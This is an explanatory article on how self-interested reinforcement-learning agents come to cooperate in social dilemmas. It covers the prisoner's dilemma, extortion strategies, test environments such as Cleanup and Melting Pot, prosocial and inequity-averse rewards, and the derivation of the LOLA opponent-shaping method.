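# How self-interested learning agents can come to cooperate: opponent shaping, peer incentives and social influence rewards

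## What does cooperation mean for agents that learn from reward?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. If all the agents share a single reward, their only problem is to coordinate. If each has its own, they can face a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Pollution and the management of shared resources are familiar human examples, and self-driving cars from rival makers may one day face similar dilemmas.

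Researchers call behaviour prosocial when it raises the sum of all agents' rewards, whatever produced it, so cooperation in this field does not imply goodwill. Each agent pursues only its own reward, unless a designer adds something to it. The question is how self-interested agents could come to behave prosocially.

### Learning from reward

An agent's policy is its rule for acting. For each situation, or state $s$, the policy gives a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each available action $a$. In most current work a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning consists of changing the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. After each action the environment pays a reward $r_t$, and the agent tries to maximise its discounted return:

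$$R=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used 0.96 for the prisoner's dilemma, so a reward 25 steps away carried about 36 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. They also multiplied the return by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average per round, so an agent that receives −1 in every round has a return of −1. The prisoner's dilemma returns below use that scale.

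To improve a policy, many algorithms climb the policy gradient. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

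The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action $a$ more likely, and $Q$ sets the size of the push. Raw returns make a clumsy signal. If every reward is negative, every action the agent tries gets pushed down, and only the differences in how hard they get pushed carry information. So implementations usually put the advantage in place of $Q$:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

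Here $V(s)$ is the policy's average return from state $s$. Actions that do better than this average become more likely, and others become less likely. The substitution reduces the noise in gradient estimates without changing their average.

With several learners the setting becomes a Markov game. In each state all $N$ agents act at once, the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent $i$ receives a reward from its own function $R_i$. Its expected return is therefore a function of everybody's parameters:

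$$V^i(\theta^1,\dots,\theta^N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^N_t)\Big]$$

Agent $i$ can change only $\theta^i$. A naive learner follows the gradient of $V^i$ with respect to its own parameters and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. They are nothing of the kind, since they are learning too, and each improvement one agent makes changes the world in which the others learn. ("Co-player" is the term Du and colleagues prefer for any other agent in such games. Much of the literature writes "opponent" even where interests partly agree.)

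### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The smallest game that shows the problem has two players and two moves. These are the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, with the row player's reward first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Game theorists label the four possible payoffs $T$ (temptation, here 0), $R$ (reward for mutual cooperation, −1), $P$ (punishment for mutual defection, −2) and $S$ (the sucker's payoff, −3). A prisoner's dilemma requires $T>R>P>S$. The usual definition adds $2R>T+S$, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than they would from steady cooperation.

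Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, separate two motives for defecting: greed, when $T>R$, and fear, when $P>S$. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while two milder related games have one each. In the stag hunt, a player defects only out of fear that the other player will defect, and in chicken (also called hawk-dove), only out of greed.

In a single round, defecting yields a reward 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. For an agent that picks its move by coin toss, the advantage is therefore +0.5 for defection and −0.5 for cooperation against any co-player. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

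Repetition changes this, because today's move can affect how the co-player behaves tomorrow. A tit-for-tat co-player, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating with it forever yields −1 per round. Defecting forever yields 0 once and −2 from then on, a discounted average of $-2\gamma$. Cooperation is the better reply once $\gamma$ exceeds one half, and at $\gamma = 0.96$ it yields −1 against −1.92 for defection. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is also worse above this threshold, because the defector gets −3 in the next round before mutual cooperation resumes. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium. So are two players who always defect, because cooperating against constant defection loses 1 each time.

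Any player can guarantee at least −2 per round by always defecting. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if the players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both players more than −2 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Each player keeps to the arrangement because deviating would bring lasting punishment. There are infinitely many of these equilibria, some fair and some lopsided, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach. That depends on how they learn, which is why researchers study learning rules.

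### Strategies that remember one round

Most experiments on the repeated game restrict agents to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating then fully describe an agent, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, CD means that the agent cooperated and its co-player defected.

| Strategy | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
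|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | any | 6/7 | 1/2 | 5/14 | 0 |

The restriction to short-memory strategies is a mild one. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory brings no benefit against a player with a short memory, because for any longer-memory strategy, some short-memory strategy would produce the same scores against that player.

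Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that it did well against opponents of varying hostility. It rewards cooperation and punishes defection immediately. But if two tit-for-tat players fall out of step by a single move, they take turns defecting on each other indefinitely, for an average payoff of −1.5 each.

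Extortion is the discovery of Press and Dyson, and it upset a common assumption about the game, that no player could impose an unfair split on the other by its own choice of strategy. An extortioner X picks its probabilities so that the long-run scores of X and its co-player Y obey

$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P)$$

whatever Y does. The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor. With $\chi=3$, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's. Y can still raise its own score by cooperating more, and full cooperation is its best reply, but each improvement hands X three times as much.

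The third row of the table applies their formulas to the payoffs used here. Against a co-player that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven. It averages about −0.71, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. The co-player averages about −1.57, less than it would get from mutual cooperation but more than the −2 it would get by always defecting. With $\chi=1$ and the remaining free parameter at its largest value, the same formulas yield tit-for-tat, so reciprocity and extortion belong to one family of strategies and differ in how they divide the gains.

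Extortion can succeed against agents that learn by improving their own score. Press and Dyson let Y change its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own score, while X kept a fixed extortion factor of 5. Y was therefore close to a naive learner. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many more they tried, Y reached full cooperation and X received its maximum score. They presented this as numerical evidence, not a proof. Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which human subjects played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing against a machine. More than half of the extortionate programs had a final average above the payoff for mutual cooperation.

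### The test worlds

In a matrix game, an agent defects by choosing a move called "defect". A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played out over many steps in a simulated world, where cooperating is a course of behaviour that an agent has to learn and may do only partly. Mu and colleagues set out the formal conditions for such a dilemma. Everyone must earn more when all follow cooperative policies than when all follow defecting ones, and a cooperator must earn more among cooperators than alone among defectors. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators, either when there are many cooperators or when there are few. Researchers use a handful of these simulated worlds repeatedly.

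The Coin Game has two agents, one red and one blue, on a small grid where red and blue coins appear at random. An agent gets +1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Defecting means taking the other agent's coins. When both agents take every coin they can, half the coins they pick up trigger the penalty, so each coin adds $1-\tfrac12\cdot 2=0$ to their combined reward on average. When each agent takes only its own colour, every coin adds 1.

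Cleanup is a public goods problem. Agents earn +1 for each apple they eat in an orchard, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a distant river, and past a certain level they stop growing. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the apples, which the others eat in the meantime. An agent defects by harvesting apples and leaving the cleaning to others. Versions of the game differ in size. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, used maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, while *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes a version with seven players.

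In Harvest, the public good already exists, and the agents have to avoid destroying it. Each apple again gives a reward of +1, and apples regrow faster where more of them remain nearby. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent defects by taking the last apples, and a single greedy agent can undo the restraint of all the others. In the versions of Cleanup and Harvest that Mu and colleagues describe, agents can also punish each other with a penalty beam that reduces the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1.

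Yang and colleagues designed the Escape Room to isolate the question of who should reward whom. One agent can earn +10 by leaving through a door if $M$ others are pulling a lever, for which each of them loses 1. If too few pull, any agent that changed position loses 1. The best possible total is $10-M$, which is 9 for two players with one at the lever and 8 for three players with two. Defecting means going to the door, or standing still, and leaving the lever to others. The game fits the definition of a social dilemma poorly, because within one episode cooperation does not leave everyone better off. When the total is highest, each agent at the lever ends with −1, but it would have had 0 if nobody had moved. The winner could fix this by giving each of them more than 1.

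A limitation of these worlds is that researchers often test agents with the same partners they trained with. Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite introduced by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, addresses this by separating the physical world, or substrate, from the agents that already live in it, the background population. Agents can train in the substrate without a time limit. They are then tested among background agents they have never met, with no further learning allowed. In some tests the new agents are the majority and must withstand a few strangers, while in others they are the minority and must pick up the local conventions. In a further type of test, copies of a single policy fill every role, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

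The original suite had more than 80 such scenarios, including versions of Cleanup, Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers still use it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, tests its agents on a two-player mining task from Melting Pot.

### Measuring cooperation

The usual measure of cooperation is collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode. Melting Pot's main score is the per-capita return, $\bar R=\frac1N\sum_i R_i$. Both are easy to compute in any environment, but neither shows how the rewards were divided among the agents.

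In the prisoner's dilemma, different behaviour can produce the same total reward. A total of −3 per round can come from two tit-for-tat players who take turns defecting, averaging −1.5 each, or from one player who always defects against another who always cooperates, at 0 and −3. Yang and colleagues report a total near −3 from a pairing in which one agent defected while the other cooperated. The defector was rewarding its partner for cooperating, so this was not plain exploitation, but the total does not show that.

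Extortion is even harder to spot. The extortioner with factor 3 and its compliant victim together average about −2.29, compared with −2 for full cooperation and −4 for full defection. On a graph of collective return, the pair looks like a modest success because it achieves 86 per cent of the possible improvement over full defection, but the extortioner gets three quarters of that improvement.

Measures of behaviour sometimes help to identify cooperation. In the Coin Game, researchers measure the share of coins that match the collector's colour, and about 50 per cent indicates that agents collect coins regardless of colour. This measure can mislead, since an agent that picks up one coin of its own colour and then stands still scores 100 per cent. The Melting Pot score can also mislead, because it averages over only the newcomers, who could score well at the expense of the agents already there.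 Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest two secondary measures, the return of the background population and the inequality within it.

They also found that agents trained to maximise collective reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. A high total reward among familiar partners is therefore weak evidence that agents can cooperate with others. Researchers studying cooperation should at least report each agent's return separately and test the agents with partners that might exploit them.

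### Three families of remedy

The three approaches differ in what they change. Opponent shaping keeps the game's rewards but changes how an agent learns, so that it chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what its co-players will learn next. LOLA, the best-known method, does this by looking one learning step ahead. A shaping agent gains from cooperation only through the game's ordinary rewards, so it has just as much reason to extort its co-players when extortion earns more reward. Peer incentivisation changes the rewards by letting agents reward or penalise one another, either through a simple gift action or through a learned rule about whom to reward and for what. This can make cooperation directly worthwhile for a co-player, but only if some agent benefits from providing the incentives. With social influence rewards, the designer gives each agent a bonus for changing what its co-players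 do, on the theory that agents who affect one another will coordinate better. The bonus does not depend on whether the influence helps or harms the co-player.

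## Why do independent learners end up defecting?

Consider two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used and no memory of earlier rounds. Player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives player 1's expected reward per round:

$$V^1=-pq-3p(1-q)-2(1-p)(1-q)=-2-p+2q$$

The slope of $V^1$ in $p$ is −1 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 always improves its reward by cooperating less, and by symmetry so does player 2. Suppose both start with a cooperation probability of 0.5 and each lowers it by 0.1. Each player gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so both rewards fall from −1.5 to −1.6. The players continue towards mutual defection, where each receives −2, even though each follows its own gradient correctly at every step.

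A parameter $\theta$ usually sets the probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the slope in $\theta$ is $-p(1-p)$. The probability falls more slowly as it approaches zero, but it never rises.

### What changes when agents remember

Agents with a memory have better equilibria available, as tit-for-tat shows. Suppose player 2 looks only at player 1's last move, and let $r$ be the amount by which player 1's cooperation raises player 2's probability of cooperating in the next round. Tit-for-tat has $r=1$, and a player that ignores the past has $r=0$. Cooperating costs player 1 a reward of 1 now and brings in $2r$ a round later, which is worth $2\gamma r$ today. So cooperation pays when

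$$r>\frac{1}{2\gamma}$$

or about 0.52 at $\gamma=0.96$.

Two learners that begin by moving at random both have $r=0$. Each finds that cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 and earns nothing back, so both start learning to defect after every outcome. If both had begun with $r$ above 0.52, their gradients would have pointed towards cooperation. A gradient only gives the direction in which a small change to the agent's current policy would most increase its payoff. It doesn't compare the equilibria that learning might reach, so nothing selects the better of the repeated game's equilibria. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

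The other underlying cause is non-stationarity, meaning that co-players keep changing as they learn. Standard reinforcement learning guarantees don't cover this. More importantly for cooperation, the naive gradient leaves out how an agent's behaviour affects what its co-player learns next. This omission makes no difference in the memoryless game, because player 2's slope is −1 whatever player 1 does. It can matter a lot when players have memory, because a player that reciprocates strongly enough turns its co-player's slope from negative to positive. Because the naive gradient ignores this effect, a naive learner has no incentive to start reciprocating.

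### Experiments with naive learners

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran an early test with Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the return from each action in each situation. After every move, it shifts its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. They varied how many past rounds their agents could see, whether the agents stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they kept exploring. Every version learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulties against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed these difficulties partly to non-stationarity. Agents did best when they saw more past rounds, used tables and explored for longer. Two decades later, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners ended up defecting,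 as have some language models trained by reinforcement learning since then.

In his final report on the same project, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (1996), Barto describes learning controllers for four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. Each elevator had its own controller, but all four received the same reward. The better of two learned systems had an average squared waiting time 12 per cent lower than that of the best existing algorithm in the comparison. These controllers were also learning at the same time, so non-stationarity alone doesn't prevent a group of learners from doing well, but it causes problems when their interests also conflict.

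Nor is defection inevitable, even without memory. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, studied Q-learners that judge each move by the last payoff it brought. The agents choose the move with the higher estimate, apart from very rare experiments, which become rarer still as the apparent loss from experimenting grows. In the standard notation, such a pair settles on cooperation if

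$$R-P>2(P-S)$$

and on defection if the inequality points the other way. To leave mutual cooperation, one agent has to try defecting, at an apparent loss of $R-P$. To leave mutual defection, both have to try cooperating in the same round, each at an apparent loss of $P-S$. The pair spends nearly all its time in whichever state is harder to leave. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the agents defect. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 for $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$, they would cooperate, even though either could gain by defecting. Waltman and Kaymak's simulations suggest that the result survives fairly well when the learning rate and the amount of exploration are more realistic. So naive learners tend to defect, but the tendency depends on the payoffs and on how the agents explore.

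### When defecting is itself a skill

In a matrix game, cooperating and defecting are equally easy. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when agents have to learn how to do either. They trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks, Q-learners that estimate returns with a neural network, on two games.

In Gathering, agents collect apples worth +1 and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a set time after two hits. The shooter gets no reward for this, so the only benefit is having the apples to itself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. Any wolf near the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there, so defecting means hunting alone.

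Leibo and colleagues then played the more cooperative and the more defecting policies from different training conditions against each other to estimate a payoff table for each game. Both games contained prisoner's dilemmas, but network size had opposite effects in them, which a payoff table can't predict. A larger network produced more defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together.

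In both of these games, agents that gave future rewards more weight defected more readily. This is surprising because a high discount factor makes cooperation sustainable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because shooting a rival brings a reward only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, followed larger groups through training in a commons game. It resembles Harvest, except that the beam removes its target for 25 steps and imposes no fine. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the task was not too hard for the algorithm. Groups went through three phases:

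| Phase | Episodes (approx.) | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | up to 900 | Wandered, then learned to seek out dense patches | Apples stayed plentiful |
| Tragedy | 900 to 1,500 | Harvested as fast as they could | At worst, under half the harvest of random play |
| Maturity | from 1,500 | Shot one another more and more often | Harvest recovered to slightly above its first level |

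The decline came from agents getting better at collecting apples. Together they harvested too fast for the apples to grow back. The recovery came from conflict, although it looks like cooperation on a graph of collective return. Agents that were out of the game could not harvest, which gave the apples more time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable.

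In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could shoot. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably inside it and earned more than they did, while the others generally stripped the rest of the map. On maps with walled regions, where all the agents could shoot, the first to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Independent learners can therefore happen to find a way to preserve a shared resource, but it may be violent and unequal.

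### Missing the better equilibrium

In the stag hunt, each player either hunts a stag, which succeeds only if both take part, or forages for a smaller but safe reward. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a single round, so the game isolates the problem of equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the players end up in.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built eight versions of a stag hunt on a 5 by 5 grid. Agents each received a reward of 25 for catching the stag together and 2 for foraging, but an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. The versions differed in whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag started in a fixed or random place, and whether it followed the nearest agent or moved at random. Yasir and colleagues trained independent agents five times in each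 version, for four million steps per run.

In five versions the agents learned to hunt together at least part of the time. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, they almost always foraged and earned a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. Longer training and a search over the algorithm's settings didn't help. But agents that first trained in a version with no reward for foraging later earned far more in the original game, so the agents were capable of learning better policies.

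The payoffs don't support fear of an unreliable partner as the explanation. With rewards of 25, 2 and −1, hunting is worthwhile if the chance that the partner hunts too exceeds 3 in 26, or about 12 per cent. A control experiment also counts against it. Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it did badly in the same three versions. Much of the trouble must be that agents exploring at random rarely land on a wandering stag together. The study is good evidence that learners can miss a better equilibrium, but weaker evidence that they miss it because they learn independently.

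### Building concern for others into the reward

If selfish rewards lead to defection, the obvious remedy is to change the rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's. Write $w$ for the weight on the partner:

$$U^1=(1-w)V^1+wV^2$$

In the memoryless prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers player 1's reward by 1 and raises player 2's by 2. If player 1 gives weight $1-w$ to its own reward and $w$ to player 2's, the slope of its objective $U^1$ in its probability of cooperating $p$ is $-(1-w)+2w=3w-1$, so gradient learning leads to cooperation once $w$ exceeds one third. At $w=\tfrac12$, player 1 in effect maximises the sum of both rewards.

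Training each agent on the group's summed reward works less well as groups grow, because each agent gets credit for rewards it did nothing to produce. It may then learn to do little while others work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, add that in realistic settings an agent may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy. They also object that a shared reward assumes away the question of how self-interested individuals come to cooperate.

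Their alternative starts from a model of human fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A person with payoff $r_i$ in a group of $N$ has the utility

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The term with $\alpha_i$ penalises an agent for being behind others, and the term with $\beta_i$ penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 0 to $-3\beta$. Cooperating with a cooperator still gives −1, so it becomes the better reply once $\beta$ exceeds one third. Two defectors get equal payoffs and incur no guilt penalty, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium and the game becomes a stag hunt. Envy adds to the loss from being exploited, which makes cooperation riskier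 unless the agents can punish each other.

In a game with many steps, agents collect rewards at different times, and comparing them moment by moment would make every apple look like an injustice. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

$$e_i^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_i^{t-1}+r_i^t$$

The number $\lambda$ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. At each step an agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two penalties, with $e$ in place of $r$ inside the comparisons. Because one apple can keep triggering a penalty until its trace fades, the penalties add up even when their weight is small. The strongest results came with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

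Groups of five agents played Cleanup and Harvest, both of which included a fining beam. Ordinary learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game, and the two penalties worked in different games.

| | Guilt (penalty for being ahead) | Envy (penalty for being behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | High collective return when all five agents have it; two of them do most of the cleaning | No improvement |
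| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, since that produces apples for others. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to hold back, and an envious agent fines over-harvesters as they do the damage, but the group loses a great deal of reward to these fines.

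When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The penalties seem to help partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up in their rewards much later.

### Who would choose such a reward?

A designer who controls every agent can give them all these rewards. Independent owners might refuse, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose two owners each choose between a selfish learner and a prosocial one with $w=\tfrac12$, and both care only about the game's ordinary payoffs. Two prosocial learners end at −1 each and two selfish ones at −2 each. If only one owner chooses the prosocial learner, that owner gets −3 and the other gets 0. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the owners face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their learners.

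The lone prosocial agent cooperates however its partner behaves, so a selfish partner learns to take advantage and the prosocial agent's owner loses. A guilty agent's cooperation is more conditional in the matrix game, where the agent still does better by defecting against a defector. In Cleanup, however, Hughes and colleagues found their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and cooperation required nearly everyone to be guilty.

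Owners have a better reason to agree in stag hunts. Peysakhovich and Lerer set the payoff for a joint hunt at 2 and for foraging at 1, and varied the payoff $g$ for hunting alone. A selfish agent hunts if it believes its partner will hunt with a probability of at least $(1-g)/(2-g)$, which is 83 per cent when $g=-4$. The same calculation for an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally gives exactly half the threshold, about 42 per cent, so this agent hunts in some situations where a selfish one would forage. A partner that is learning from its own rewards then learns to hunt too, and both receive higher rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player stag hunts a sufficiently prosocial agent can steer learning to the better equilibrium even if its partner is selfish. In their simulations of the matrix game, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two.

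The advantage has limits even there. Among five agents on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial made joint hunting much more likely, but one prosocial agent had little effect when every agent was connected to every other. In a five-player game where everyone's success depended on the lowest effort by any player, groups coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. One prosocial agent also helped little in a grid-world stag hunt, where the pair seldom reached the stag together by chance. The advantage also depends on having a partner that can learn, since a selfish agent does better than a prosocial one when its partner keeps foraging regardless.

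In a social dilemma, a learning partner makes matters worse for an altruistic agent because the partner learns to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this and recommend conditionally cooperative strategies for such games. A conditionally cooperative agent can keep its selfish reward, but it has to learn to reciprocate strongly enough that its co-player gains by cooperating.

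## How does LOLA turn self-interest into reciprocity?

A naive learner has no incentive to start reciprocating, because its gradient leaves out what the co-player will learn. One solution is to build reciprocity in by hand. In 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained a fully cooperative policy and a defecting one, and had their agent switch between them to encourage its co-player to cooperate. That year Foerster and colleagues instead included the co-player's learning in the agent's learning rule, without changing the agent's reward. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds one term to the naive gradient.

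### From the naive update to LOLA

Two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ and expected returns $V^1$ and $V^2$. A naive player 1 with step size $\delta$ makes the update

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

This ignores player 2's own next learning step. If player 2 is a naive learner with learning rate $\eta$, that step is

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

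The step depends on $\theta^1$, because player 1's behaviour affects which changes would raise player 2's return. So a LOLA agent maximises the return it would get after the step, $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion around the current parameters puts this return at about

$$V^1+(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\Delta\theta^2$$

The added term is the change in player 1's return that player 2's step will cause, so it is positive if that step will benefit player 1.

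Player 1 now differentiates this expression with respect to its own parameters. The added part is a product of two factors that both depend on $\theta^1$, so the product rule gives two new terms:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1}_{\text{shaping}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\,\Delta\theta^2}_{\text{dropped}}$$

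The shaping term measures how player 1 can redirect player 2's step to its own benefit. The other term takes the step as given and measures how it changes the slope that player 1 faces. Foerster and colleagues dropped this second term because their interest was in shaping the co-player's learning, and they left its effect to later work. Substituting player 2's step into the shaping term gives the LOLA update:

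$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The correction multiplies two quantities. The gradient of $V^1$ with respect to $\theta^2$ measures how player 1's return responds to changes in player 2's policy. The mixed second derivative of $V^2$ measures how player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns. In OpenAI's post announcing the method, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the players are called Alice and Bob, and Alice changes her policy so that Bob's next learning step benefits her more. Bob's return $V^2$ appears in the rule only because it determines what he will learn, so the rule gives no weight to his welfare.

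The rate $\eta$ is the learning rate player 1 assumes player 2 has. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) points out that $\eta$ need not equal player 2's actual learning rate, so in practice it sets how much weight player 1 gives to shaping.

### Reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Player 1 reacts to player 2's last move. It cooperates with probability $a$ after a defection and $a+r$ after cooperation, so $r$ is its reciprocity, as before. In the long run player 1 cooperates at the rate $a+rq$. With the payoffs used so far, each player gets −2, loses 1 if it cooperates and gains 2 if the other does. The long-run average returns are therefore

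$$V^1=-2-a+q(2-r)$$

$$V^2=-2+2a+q(2r-1)$$

Player 2's slope in $q$ is $2r-1$, so it learns to cooperate once $r$ passes 0.5, which is the earlier threshold of $1/2\gamma$ without discounting. Player 1 would benefit from that, since its return rises by $2-r$ for each unit of $q$. But the naive slope of $V^1$ in $r$ is $-q$, because reciprocity makes player 1 cooperate more often and each act of cooperation lowers its return by 1. The naive gradient holds $q$ fixed, so it omits the gain from player 2 learning to cooperate. A naive player 1 therefore reciprocates less and less.

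The correction supplies the missing benefit. The slope of $V^1$ in $q$ is $2-r$, and the mixed derivative of $V^2$ in $r$ and $q$ is 2. Player 1's slope in $r$ under LOLA is then

$$-q+2\eta(2-r)$$

At $q=0.5$ and $r=0.2$ this equals $-0.5+3.6\eta$, so reciprocity grows once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.14.

Player 2 receives $2a$ from player 1's baseline rate $a$ whatever player 2 does, so $a$ has no effect on what player 2 learns. The correction for $a$ is therefore zero, and the slope for $a$ remains −1. As a LOLA agent learns, it reduces its unconditional cooperation while increasing its conditional cooperation.

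In the run below, both players have a step size of 0.1, player 1 assumes $\eta=0.6$, and the probabilities stop at 0 and 1.

| Step | $a$ | $r$ | $q$ | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −1.59 | −1.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

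Both players' payoffs fall at first. Player 2 keeps shifting towards defection until player 1's reciprocity passes 0.5 at the second step, and then starts shifting towards cooperation. By the end, player 1 copies player 2's last move exactly, as in tit-for-tat, and both cooperate. From the same start, a naive player 1 loses nearly all its reciprocity, and both players end with a payoff of −2.

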